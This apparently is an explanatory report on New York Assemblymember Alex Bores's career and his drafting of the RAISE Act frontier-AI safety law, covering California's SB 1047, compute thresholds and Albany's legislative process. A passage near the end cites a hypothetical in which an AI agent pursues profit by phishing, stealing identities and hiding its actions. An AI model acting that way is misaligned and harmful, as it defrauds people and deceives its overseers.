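# Alex Bores's technical background and his authorship of New York's RAISE Act

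## The RAISE Act, its California predecessor and how New York makes a law

Alex Bores, a Democrat, represents part of Manhattan in the New York State Assembly, the lower house of the state's legislature. He has a master's degree in computer science and worked for nearly five years at the data company Palantir. He wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, and steered it through the legislature in 2025 with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Roughly, the Act requires the companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish a plan for preventing disasters and to tell the state within days if something goes badly wrong. By November 2025, when Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025) appeared, Bores was also running for Congress, and his work on AI became an issue in that race.

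Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on December 19, 2025, after the legislature agreed to rewrite much of it in the new year. Lawmakers introduced the rewrite on January 6, 2026 and finished passing it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state opened a registration portal for large developers on November 10, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). California and Illinois have enacted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with New York's.

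### What counts as a frontier model

"Frontier model" is the AI industry's informal term for one of the most advanced models of its time. A law needs a more precise definition, so lawmakers in both California and New York set a threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training.

An operation here is a single step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Engineers call these steps floating-point operations, or FLOPs. They are easy to confuse with parameters, because both counts are enormous and they tend to grow together. A model's parameters (or weights) are the numbers stored inside it that turn an input into an output, and their count is the model's size. Training sets those numbers. The computer gives the model a stretch of text, checks its predictions, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this across trillions of words. The operation count is all the arithmetic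 in that process, so it depends on how big the model is and also on how much data the developer trains it on. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a fragment of text, on average a bit shorter than a word. Take a model with 500 billion parameters. Training it on 10 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^25 operations, which is under the line. Training it on 40 trillion takes about 1.2 × 10^26, which is over. The two models are exactly the same size, and only the second is legally a frontier model.

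Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, a reprint of an early 2025 MIT Technology Review article, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at an estimated 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. Bores told MIT Technology Review at the time that the bill was not about "any model that exists right now."

Lawmakers use training computation as a proxy for danger partly because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. More computation has also generally produced more capable models, and a model has to be quite capable before it could help someone build a biological weapon. A cost threshold is meant to keep the rules from applying to small companies. California's 2024 bill and the RAISE Act as it passed in June 2025 both applied only to models whose training computation cost more than $100 million. The amended Act has no cost threshold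 and instead reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Neither number measures danger directly. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports critics' worry that a test based on computation would become outdated, catching routine models as computing gets cheaper and missing small ones that more efficient training has made dangerous. A developer can make a strong small model by knowledge distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a bigger one. The June 2025 text of the RAISE Act covered some distilled models, but the amended Act doesn't mention them.

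### SB 1047

Most of these ideas reached New York from California, where State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the bill, shows how much it asked of developers. Before training a model above the thresholds, a company had to:

- protect the model against theft and tampering,
- build in the ability to shut it down completely,
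- write and follow a "safety and security protocol" (a safety plan, in plainer words) setting out how it would test for and reduce the risk of "critical harm", and publish a redacted copy.

Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example through a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Weapons of mass destruction also counted if they caused mass casualties. (The RAISE Act of June 2025 used the same term but specified 100 people dead or seriously injured and raised the damage to $1 billion.) If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained after testing, the company could not release the model.

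The bill would have required an outside auditor to review each company's compliance every year from 2026. A company had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, meaning an event that raised the risk of critical harm, such as someone stealing the model's weights. Employees who raised concerns got legal protection. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. At the $100 million minimum, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

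The bill also required operators of very large computing clusters to check the identity of any customer buying enough computation to train a covered model. To fall under this rule, a cluster had to be capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about eleven and a half days. The bill also created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and a plan for a public computing cluster.

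An earlier draft of the bill passed the California Senate 32 to 1. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as the bill's sponsors, and trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce among its opponents. Google, Meta and OpenAI later opposed the bill, as did senior Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

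The shutdown requirement, known as the "kill switch," drew some of the sharpest criticism. Some developers release their weights for anyone to download, and they cannot switch off copies running on other people's machines. Tech:NYC's *What New York Can Learn from California's AI Safety Bill Failure*, written for New York's technology industry, called the switch extremely burdensome and cited it as proof that regulators did not understand the technology. The open-source objection, at least, does not fit the final bill, which required a shutdown only of models and copies "controlled by a developer." The Assembly committee had already told open-source users in June that the models they downloaded would contain no such switch. Bores later faced the same accusation in Albany, that lawmakers didn't know what they were regulating.

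Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he allowed that California might have to act alone. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller specialized models might turn out just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a company used its model, so a large system doing something trivial would face strict standards while a small one making critical decisions would face none.

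The point about small models is a valid criticism of any rule of this kind. The point about setting is less convincing for the harms SB 1047 targeted, because a general-purpose chatbot could help with a weapon without being installed in a "high-risk environment." Newsom also didn't propose another measure. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported that he enlisted outside experts to help the state. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a successor, SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold.

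SB 53 kept the threshold that the governor had criticized but dropped the stricter duties for developers above it. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law makes developers publish and report, but it doesn't mandate audits or ban the release of a risky model. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025), Bores and Gounardes welcomed the new law that day and used it to press for their own bill.

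Bores had begun drafting well before that, working from the vetoed bill and the complaints about it. "We focused a lot on what the feedback was for 1047," he told MIT Technology Review. His draft kept the safety plans and outside audits but left out the kill switch, the new board and the public computing cluster. In Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill*, he described the result as "simplified and streamlined" but aimed at the same problem.

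### How a bill becomes law in Albany

New York's legislature has an Assembly of 150 members and a Senate of 63, according to the New York State Assembly's *Legislative Process and You*. Both houses must pass identical text, so legislators usually introduce a bill in both, with a sponsor and a number in each. The RAISE Act was A6453 in the Assembly, sponsored by Bores, and S6953 in the Senate, sponsored by Gounardes.

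The New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process* sets out the stages a bill goes through. It first goes to a committee, which can approve, reject or hold it. Some bills then go to a second committee. A bill that gets through committee joins the house's calendar, where it has to "age" for three session days to give members time to read it, unless the governor sends a message asking for an immediate vote. In the Assembly, it then goes on the debate list. Members can question the sponsor on the floor before they vote, and those exchanges go into the official record.

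Sponsors can amend a bill as often as they like, and each amended version gets a letter. A6453 is the bill as Bores introduced it in March 2025, A6453-A is the first amended version, and A6453-B is the second, which passed in June. The letters matter because even specialists disagree about what each version contained. Cooley lists an annual third-party audit and whistleblower protections among the things that the 2026 rewrite removed. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) places both removals in an earlier amendment, before the governor was involved. MultiState's account seems more likely, since it also reports that Bores dropped the whistleblower section because he thought state labor law already covered most of it.

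After both houses pass a bill, the legislature has to deliver it formally to the governor, which can take months. Her time to act begins on delivery. While the legislature is in session, she has ten days, not counting Sundays, and a bill she neither signs nor vetoes becomes law. After the final adjournment for the year, she has thirty days, and a bill she hasn't signed by then dies, which is known as a pocket veto. The RAISE Act passed in June and Hochul signed it in December, so everyone with an interest in the bill had half a year to lobby her. She signed it on a Friday that City & State (2025) described as the deadline for nearly all the bills she had left.

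She could also negotiate a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon pass a second bill changing the first. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), a guide from a group that campaigns for open government, gives an invented example. Suppose the legislature cuts the limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the bill but doesn't want the headlines that a veto would bring, so she signs it in return for a promise that lawmakers will raise the limit to $12,000 in the new year.

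Some chapter amendments only fix a wrong section number, while others remove most of the bill's substance. The governor's staff negotiate them in private with the leaders of both houses and the sponsors, and the public sees the wording only when the second bill appears, usually between January and March. As far as Reinvent Albany knows, these agreements are informal and no court would enforce them, though the group had not heard of one falling through. A sponsor can refuse the changes, but the governor can still veto the bill, and legislators in Albany don't override vetoes.

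Hochul uses this power often. New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025) counted 228 bills that year that she vetoed or agreed to sign only with amendments, 27 percent of the total. City & State counted 140 vetoes, which leaves almost 90 bills that became law on condition that the legislature change them.

So the text that both houses pass in June may not be the law that companies have to follow. The RAISE Act's amendment, which the New York State Senate publishes as S8828, repeals the whole article that the June bill had added to state law and replaces it with a new one under the same name. It also changes the effective date. The June bill was due to take effect ninety days after signing, which Alston & Bird, another law firm, calculated as March 19, 2026. A signed bill remains the law until the governor signs its amendment. Hochul signed this one on March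 27, so by the calendar the June version was in force for eight days.

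## From Cornell and Palantir to the State Assembly, 2008 to 2022

Bores came to computing fairly late. He grew up on Manhattan's Upper East Side, and in 2008 and 2009 he worked in constituent services for City Council Member Jessica Lappin, helping residents sort out problems with city agencies. He then studied work, unions and employment at Cornell University's School of Industrial and Labor Relations.

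In 1998, when he was eight, Bores joined his father on a picket line during a dispute between broadcast technicians and their employer. The Cornell Daily Sun's *NY Assemblyman Alex Bores ’13, Architect of AI Regulation Bill, Mounts Run* (2025) reports that the experience led him to study labor relations at Cornell. There he won election as student trustee, joined the debate team and helped run a campaign against Nike, which had refused severance pay to 1,800 workers in Honduras. Cornell and other universities cancelled their Nike contracts, and in 2010 the company paid the workers $1.5 million.

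Ballotpedia's *Alex Bores* dates his Cornell degree to 2013 and his computing degree, a master's from Georgia Tech, to 2020, so he had spent more than four years at Palantir, beginning as a data scientist, before he finished the master's.

| Years | Where | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | Council Member Jessica Lappin's office | Constituent services |
| to 2013 | Cornell University | Bachelor's degree, industrial and labor relations |
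| 2013–2014 | Cornerstone Research, an economic consulting firm | Consultant |
| November 2014 – March 2019 | Palantir | Data scientist, then project lead, enterprise lead and US government lead |
| 2019–2020 | Merlon Intelligence | Head of the commercial division and acting general manager |
| to 2020 | Georgia Tech | Master's degree in computer science, specializing in machine learning |
| 2020–2022 | Promise | Head of customer success, then president of a practice covering transportation and tax |

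Bores usually rounds these figures up. He says he spent almost five years at Palantir, but going by the dates, it was four years and four months. He also says he worked in tech for nearly a decade before running for office, but by the same dates it was a little over seven years.

### Palantir

Palantir sells software that combines an organization's scattered records so people can search them for patterns and connections. According to East Side Feed's *One-time Exec at Controversial Tech Giant Enters Dem Assembly Race*, a local news report on Bores's first campaign, the CIA helped found the company, and its early reputation came from tracking terrorists after the September 11 attacks. Bores joined at 24 and had no grand goal in joining, he told a panel of journalists in The New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026). Barack Obama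 was president, Bores was a Democrat who thought government could do good but had to prove it, and Palantir's leader said the company existed to make government work.

A data scientist writes programs that clean, combine and analyze data. The project Bores mentions most is the Justice Department's pursuit of "pill mills", clinics and pharmacies that hand out opioids with little medical reason. An investigator would want software for this because a single prescription looks ordinary, and a pharmacy that dispenses far more than its neighbors stands out only when someone compares all their records.

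He lists a good deal of other work for government:

- cases against big banks over the Great Recession, in which he says the Justice Department recovered $20 billion,
- Medicare fraud,
- epidemic monitoring for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, together with another contractor,
- supplies and staffing for veterans' hospitals,
- violent crime in New York City,
- cybersecurity software, after Chinese hackers got into millions of US security-clearance records, his own among them.

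These descriptions come from Bores and his campaigns. The $20 billion figure shows roughly how large the bank cases were, but not how much Palantir's software, let alone one employee, contributed to them.

By the end of his time at Palantir, Bores was managing more than analyzing. For his last two years he was US government lead, with a focus on partnerships, and part of his job was to work with other companies to get agencies better prices. City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) describes him as one of a few people leading the company's federal business when he left. The Family Online Safety Institute's biography, *Alex Bores*, calls him a former software engineer, which fits some of his work but leaves out the management.

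### Two patents on one search system

Bores is a named inventor on two US patents owned by Palantir. Patent Leaderboard's *Alexander Bores*, an entry in a database of inventors, lists one from December 2021 and one from April 2023. The name, employer and city in the entry all match his. The patents have the same title, and each names 17 inventors. Palantir applied for the second while the first was still pending, so it is probably a continuation, meaning a further set of claims on the same invention.

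The invention deals with a problem in searching very large collections of documents. Search software is fast because it builds an index in advance, like the index of a book, and looks words up there instead of reading every page. But the index goes out of date whenever an investigator tags a document, corrects a name or links a person to a bank account. Rebuilding it after every change would take far too long, and if it isn't updated, searches miss the newest work.

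*Multi-database document search system architecture* (Schwartz, Bores and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that avoids this problem by using two databases. One holds the main collection and its index, and the other holds only recent changes. When a user searches, the system checks the index and also searches the second database, which is quick because that database is small. The system periodically writes the accumulated changes into the first database and rebuilds the index.

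Suppose the collection has ten million emails, and this morning a team linked forty of them to one trader. A search for the trader finds the older links through the index and the forty new ones in the second database, so users don't have to wait for the index to be rebuilt. The system also uses templates to turn documents into "objects", such as people or companies, and the links between them, so users can search for these as well as for words.

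This is useful database engineering, not machine learning; the patent's abstract describes no model that learns from data. The patents show that Bores helped design software as well as sell it, although a list of 17 names doesn't show how much he contributed.

### Why he left

Immigration and Customs Enforcement, or ICE, was a Palantir customer before Bores arrived. One arm of the agency investigates crimes such as trafficking, and another carries out deportations. Early in Donald Trump's first term, Palantir said it worked with the investigators and not with the deportation arm. In 2017 The Intercept reported that both arms were using a case management system Palantir had built. Critics inside and outside the company were urging it to drop the contract well before Bores left, and hundreds of employees reportedly signed a petition.

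Bores says he left because of this contract. "I never did any of that work and I objected to it internally," he told East Side Feed in 2022, adding that he quit when Palantir decided to renew it without the safeguards he was recommending. His campaign spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, told City & State in January 2026 that he made plans to leave once it was clear Palantir would let ICE use its software for deportations. She said he gave up an offer of stock options and declined to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

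City & State pointed out that Bores didn't leave quickly. By the time he left in March 2019, the public criticism was two years old and he had another job lined up. ICE renewed the contract that August, which Cass said he had thought likely. Bores mentioned only conversations with colleagues when describing how he had objected, but Cass said Bores had also turned down a government request to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract.

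The dates don't rule out Bores's explanation, since a company can decide on a contract months before signing it. But they fit Cass's version, in which he saw the renewal coming, better than his own 2022 wording, in which he quit after Palantir made its decision. In February 2026, Bloomberg News reported that Bores had faced a claim about sexual comments at Palantir and gave conflicting accounts of the circumstances of his departure, which Bores disputed.

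Attack advertisements in the congressional race later cited his years at Palantir. Bores now says the work the company's leaders are enabling is "bad for America."

### An early look at transformers

Bores left Palantir for Merlon Intelligence, a now-defunct startup that sold banks software for spotting money laundering. He told Tech Brew that he had worked at an AI startup that used "early versions of transformers" and "ended up going under." He didn't name the company, but his description fits Merlon.

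A transformer is a design for a neural network, a program whose parameters a developer sets by training. Researchers at Google published the design in 2017, and nearly all of today's chatbots use it or a variant of it. The program splits a text into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. In a step called attention, it calculates how relevant the other tokens are to each token, turns those scores into weights that add up to one, and blends in information from the other tokens in proportion to those weights. The program repeats this step through many layers, and by the end the numbers for each token reflect the meaning of the passage around it.

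An invented example shows why a firm like Merlon might care about transformers. A bank is checking a customer named Maria Lopez, and its software finds a news story with the sentence "Lopez sold the business to Grant before he pleaded guilty to fraud." A program that only looks for names near the word "fraud" would flag Lopez. A well-trained transformer will give "Grant" a heavy weight when it processes "he", so it has a good chance of identifying Grant as the one who pleaded guilty.

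The design also made very large models practical. Earlier language programs mostly read text one word at a time. A transformer can process all the tokens in a training passage at once, which suits chips that do thousands of multiplications in parallel. Without something like it, developers would have struggled to train a language model with 10^26 operations, and lawmakers would have had no reason to write that number into a bill.

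Bores told Tech Brew that the AI products he worked with were "not that great" and that he hadn't expected the technology to advance as fast as it did. That is a modest admission for a politician to make about his main credential. He had watched the technology disappoint paying customers only a few years before he wrote a bill about its dangers.

He finished the Georgia Tech master's in 2020 with a specialization in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Studying it would have taught him the later bill's vocabulary (parameters, training, the cost of computation), but he graduated more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so any knowledge he has of the models the bill covers must have come from elsewhere.

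His last job before politics was at Promise, a startup that works with local governments and utilities to offer relief and interest-free payment plans to people who are behind on their bills. He says this work helped 50,000 people in four states keep their heat and water on during the pandemic. In a Ballotpedia survey, he instead gave the figure as 50,000 families, which would mean many more people. The FOSI biography says he "built" the relief software, but his titles at Promise suggest a broader and less hands-on role, since they included "customer success", the tech industry's term for helping clients get results from a product they have already bought.

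Bores built some software, deployed software for customers, and managed teams and contracts. None of this is AI research, and he hasn't claimed that it is. AI researchers invent new kinds of models or training methods, or run experiments to find out what existing models can do and why. In City & State's *Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York’s AI regulations*, a March 2025 interview, Bores said that he had helped to develop and deploy early AI, "not anything like what we're on the frontier of now."

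In the same interview he gave as much weight to knowing how technology companies run and what their incentives are as to understanding the technology. Knowing the companies may well have been more useful for writing a law about them. A rule that makes a developer write a safety plan and report incidents depends on how people inside the firm behave under deadlines, which someone who has run a commercial division has seen firsthand. His career did not give him direct experience of training a model near the bill's threshold or of testing one for dangerous abilities.

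### The 2022 race

In December 2021 Dan Quart, who had represented the 73rd Assembly District on Manhattan's East Side since 2011, announced he was leaving. Bores entered the race in the first week of March 2022. He was already a Democratic district leader, a local party post, and in that role he had written the code that put the Roosevelt Island Tram's schedule on online maps. He had also founded a nonprofit, Foresight Partners, to train campaigns in cybersecurity after foreign interference in the 2016 election.

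Bores explained the move in "The RAISE Act," a 2025 episode of Nathan Labenz's AI podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*. Until then, he said, he had been "downstream of policy, often trying to fix it with tech." He saw a seat in the legislature as a chance to go "upstream" and design the policy properly from the start. Promise is a fair example. Software can spread a family's unpaid water bill over a year, but it can't change what the state allows a utility to do when the family misses a payment.

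A friend also made the more practical argument that Bores could quit after a term or two if he was unhappy or ineffective, but couldn't choose when a seat would open up.

Our Town's *Alex Bores Plans to Tackle Politics Like He’s Tackled Tech* (2022) lists school and transit funding, renewable energy and affordable housing as Bores's campaign issues. It also reports that he had raised over $83,000 for the primary, the most of any candidate up to then. He did not run on AI, and his main technology proposal was a digital privacy law that would let customers find out how companies shared their data and delete it when they left a service. He told East Side Feed that he wanted to protect New Yorkers from companies that combine data into large sets. Asked about overreach at Palantir, where he had worked, he said that none of the work he knew of there had combined data from different customers.

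Bores won the Democratic primary on June 28, 2022 with 3,207 votes (28.6 percent), 439 more than Adam Roberts, who came second. The district is safely Democratic, so the primary effectively decided the seat. In November he beat the Republican, David Casavis, with 73.7 percent of the vote. He took office on January 1, 2023.

Throughout the campaign, Bores said he would be "the first Democrat in Albany with a degree in computer science," as he put it in his Ballotpedia survey. By late 2025 he had broadened the claim, telling The Cornell Daily Sun that he was the first Democrat elected in New York State "at any level" with such a degree, "a fact I find 10 percent cool and 90 percent horrifying."

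The first version is plausible, and someone could check it against the biographies of past legislators and statewide officials. The second is nearly impossible to check, because New York has thousands of town, village and school board members and nobody keeps a register of what they studied. Both versions cover only Democrats, so neither rules out an earlier Republican.

On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz introduced Bores as the only Democrat in state government with the degree. Bores replied, "I'm happy to say I'm no longer the only 1," but didn't name the others. The FOSI biography, which is recent enough to mention the RAISE Act, still calls him the only one.

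Bores recalled in the March 2025 interview with City & State that people often responded to the distinction in 2022 with "So what?" OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, three weeks after his election, and Bores said "no one has ever said that to me since."

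## First technology bills and the drafting of the RAISE Act, 2023 to March 2025

Bores's early technology work in Albany had little to do with AI. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he mentioned pushing state agencies to use cloud computing, renting storage and processing power from a company's data centers instead of running their own servers. He argued that this would let agencies deliver services faster.

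He also helped pass a law on the ownership of employees' inventions. Some employment contracts, mostly in the tech industry, gave a company the rights to anything a worker created while on the payroll, including things made at home that had nothing to do with the job. This discouraged people from starting companies. California had already restricted these clauses, and Bores copied its rule exactly. By his account, the industry came to support the bill, even though it limited what companies could claim, because an exact copy meant no additional work for them.

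### The AI bills beside the RAISE Act

By March 2025 Bores had about eight AI bills that he called priorities. One, based on a 2024 Colorado law, would have set basic standards for AI systems that make important decisions about consumers. He introduced it on January 8, 2025, and a year later it was still in the same committee and had no cosponsors, according to the bill tracker PRIA's page *Enacts the "New York artificial intelligence consumer protection act"*. Bores had told City & State that a different consumer bill, from State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, would probably move faster.

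Another bill dealt with fake images and recordings. Bores wanted to encourage the use of C2PA, a free standard that an industry coalition developed for labeling media. A camera or image generator that follows the standard attaches a record of each file's origin and edits, and signs the record cryptographically so that software can detect tampering. But anyone can remove the record, so its absence doesn't show that a file is fake unless almost all authentic files carry one. Bores put the necessary share at 90 or 95 percent, and argued that people would then instantly distrust a picture without a record.

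He was surprised when companies objected. "You'd be shocked at the level of pushback," he told The Cognitive Revolution, since he was only encouraging a standard that the industry had written. That undersells his own bill, A6540, which would have *required* companies to attach this kind of data to whatever their AI systems produced. A company can quite consistently like a voluntary standard and dislike a legal duty. The tracking service BillTrack50 still had A6540 in committee in autumn 2025. (It had the RAISE Act's Assembly number in committee too, because the text that became law carried the Senate's number, so these entries show only what happened to the Assembly's copy.)

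His training-data bill, A6578, got further: the Assembly passed it and sent it to the Senate. It would have required developers of generative AI to post a summary of the datasets they trained on. Bores said the summary would show whether the data contained copyrighted work or information that identifies people.

In May 2025 Bores was also working on legal protection for companies that test whether their models can produce child sexual abuse material. The obvious test is to try to make the model produce an illegal image, but a tester who succeeds may be committing a crime. Bores wanted to protect this testing while strengthening the rules against the material.

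Bores's technical background probably mattered most for the C2PA and testing bills, since a legislator wouldn't think to write either one without knowing that the standard exists or how companies test models. The inventions law instead required knowledge of tech contracts and of how much companies dislike following two versions of one rule. Bores kept returning to that second point. He preferred text that another state or the industry had already produced, even when he thought it imperfect. He said the Colorado copy wasn't "the be-all and end-all" of consumer regulation.

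### Three either-or questions

Bores sorts AI bills by whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI, whether they deal with the near term or the long term, and whether they cover one use of AI or AI models in general. By "near term" he means harms that are already here, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

AI bills can be sorted into eight kinds by whether they are optimistic or pessimistic, near-term or long-term, and limited to a single use or general. Bores told City & State that most AI bills in state legislatures are pessimistic and near-term, and cover either a single use or AI generally. His bill modeled on Colorado's was also pessimistic and near-term. The RAISE Act is pessimistic and long-term, and it is general because it applies to a powerful model whatever people use it for.

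Few legislators were working on similar bills when the RAISE Act appeared in March 2025. MultiState, which was then tracking 781 AI bills in 47 states, called it the first major AI safety bill of the year. Pluribus News had already noted frontier-model bills in Illinois and Massachusetts. By May, Bores knew of about six states pursuing such rules, and he said the sponsors were all on a group text.

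Bores said he chose this area because few others were focused on it, not because he thought it was the only one that mattered. That's a sensible way for a legislator to pick a project, but it doesn't show that the danger is real, since an area may have few bills because it needs no law. As evidence of the danger, his memo accompanying the draft cited a 2023 survey in which, as Pluribus News summarized it, between a third and a half of top AI researchers saw a 10 percent chance of an AI system going rogue and imperiling humanity.

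Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, thought the focus on catastrophe was a mistake. She told MIT Technology Review that it overlooked harms such as workplace surveillance, injuries from working at speeds set by software, and the strain data centers put on local power grids. Bores didn't dispute that current harms needed laws, and he had addressed some of them in other bills.

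His constituents weren't asking for a frontier-model law either. He guessed that AI wouldn't rank near the top in a poll of his district, where people worried about the cost of living, safety and schools. But when he mentioned his background, they tended to thank him and say they were terrified. The RAISE Act grew from his own interest in the subject, supported by a vague public unease.

### Two drafts before a bill

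Bores told Tech Brew that he wrote the first draft of the RAISE Act in August 2024 and sent it to "all of the major developers." Elsewhere he has dated the draft to July or August and said he sent it to five or six developers. They returned it with proposed changes marked on the text. He wrote a second draft in December, received another round of proposed changes, and published the bill in March 2025.

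On either date, he finished the first draft before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so he was revising the California bill while it was still pending and using the public fight over it to decide what to change. He could take account of the veto only in the December draft, along with later analyses of the bill's failure, such as the one Tech:NYC addressed to New York's lawmakers in October.

SB 1047 was the most important source for the bill's text, but Bores also drew on promises companies had already made. He told the International Association of Privacy Professionals, in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, that the bill largely replicated companies' voluntary commitments during the Biden administration and at a 2024 summit in Seoul. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he said he was motivated by companies' failure to keep to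 the spirit of the 2023 White House commitments. He said they weren't doing the right safety checks and were releasing models without public safety documents.

Basing the bill on promises the companies had already made to the White House was clever drafting, because a developer would find it awkward to call a safety plan unworkable after promising to do much the same thing. It also limited how far the bill could go, and Bores described the result as a floor.

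Developers received early drafts of the bill well before most people could read them. In January 2025, after two drafts had gone to developers, Assemblymember Edward Ra, a Republican who co-chaired a caucus of younger lawmakers with Bores, had not yet seen one. Bores said he knew from working in tech that "sometimes things are written in a way that's impossible to comply with," and developers were the most likely to spot such rules because they would have to follow them. They also had the most to gain from weaker rules, so the value of consulting them depends on which of their edits Bores accepted.

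### Ninety percent of what?

Bores has said he accepted about 95 percent of the public criticisms of SB 1047. In May 2025 he told The Cognitive Revolution that he had incorporated "probably 90%" of what industry sent him. Both figures are his own estimates, and outsiders would need the marked-up drafts to check the second.

Bores responded to many of the public criticisms of California's SB 1047. He dropped the kill switch, exempted universities and removed the term "advanced persistent threat", which SB 1047 had used in connection with attempts to steal information during training. Pluribus News, which reviewed the draft just before he introduced it, reported fines of 5 percent of the cost of training, or 15 percent for a repeat violation, half of SB 1047's maximums. According to the National Law Review, the bill didn't hold companies responsible for critical harms if they had only further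 trained someone else's frontier model.

But he rejected the main objection in Newsom's veto message, that a law should consider where people use a model and shouldn't cover only the largest ones. Hugging Face, an AI company that had opposed SB 1047, was still making a similar argument in January 2025, when it said regulation should focus on specific applications. This objection might be a small share of the total criticisms, but accepting it would have required a completely different bill.

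Bores arguably made another problem worse by leaving out the board that would have approved updates to SB 1047's definitions. The board might have eased the worry about an outdated computation threshold. Bores answered that legislators could change the definition themselves, and he told companies he would happily adopt a better one if industry and academia agreed on it.

The 90 percent figure counts only the edits people sent, so objections that no one submitted as edits can't lower it. It also gives a corrected definition the same weight as a deleted audit requirement. Bores told Transformer that some companies offered "very substantive engagement" while others gave no feedback, and he singled out California venture capital groups for refusing to exchange real red lines.

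Developers' later comments suggest that the remaining disagreements were serious. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had "some concerns" about the bill after it passed, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. He called some of its key definitions overly broad or unclear and saw a real risk to smaller companies. Bores says he consulted companies like Anthropic, so either Anthropic hadn't raised these points in the earlier rounds or the changes hadn't satisfied it.

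Bores's description also changed. In May he called the process "very collaborative" and said it was in no way a fight. A few weeks later, with less than two weeks left in the Senate's session, he said in *Frontier Model Safety*, a talk to AI safety researchers, that no individual company had publicly opposed the bill but many big ones were "privately really pushing back." Both descriptions could be true, since a company can send useful edits and still hope the bill fails. The 90 percent figure is therefore better evidence that Bores listened to industry than that industry was content.

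### Making developers pay for harm

One of Bores's eight priorities took almost the opposite approach to the RAISE Act. It would have let developers decide how to keep a model safe, and made them pay if it hurt someone. In March 2025 he described it to City & State as making companies "strictly liable for anything that goes wrong." Under strict liability, a company has to pay for a harm even if it took every reasonable precaution.

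The bill he introduced on June 9, the New York State Assembly's *Understanding artificial intelligence act* (2025), or A8833, was a good deal narrower than that. It used SB 1047's thresholds for computation and cost. The developer would be liable only if:

- the injured person was not a user of the model,
- the model caused the injury by doing something that would be negligent, a crime or a deliberate civil wrong if a sane adult did it,
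- neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended this or could reasonably have anticipated it.

Under the bill, a developer's responsibility for its model most resembled an employer's responsibility for an employee. Employers often have to pay for an employee's carelessness at work, even if they hired and supervised that employee well. Since many wrongs depend on what someone intended, the bill told courts to presume that a model had whatever state of mind they would infer in a person who acted the same way. The developer could try to rebut this, but not by arguing that AI systems have no mental states. It could also defend itself by proving that the model had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job.

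*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives an example of the gap such a law would fill. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides what it is doing. The user has done nothing wrong. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims would have to prove that the developer skipped a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one. Under strict liability, they would only have to show what the agent did and that nobody using or modifying it could have foreseen it.

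A safety plan takes effect before any harm occurs, so legislators must first agree that the risk justifies the cost. Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that liability avoids this dispute because developers pay only if advanced AI turns out to be dangerous, and in proportion to the danger. Liability also gives a company a reason to keep looking for dangers that no regulator has thought of, whereas a company subject to a fixed requirement can stop once it has met it.

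This argument is strong for identity theft but weaker for the disasters covered by the RAISE Act. Once damages exceed everything a developer owns, further deaths cost it nothing more. A8833 also excluded harm that the user intended, so a developer would owe nothing under the bill if a terrorist used its model to help make a biological weapon, which is one of the main cases the RAISE Act was meant to prevent. A8833 would have worked better alongside the RAISE Act than alone. It was still in committee on January 7, 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833*.

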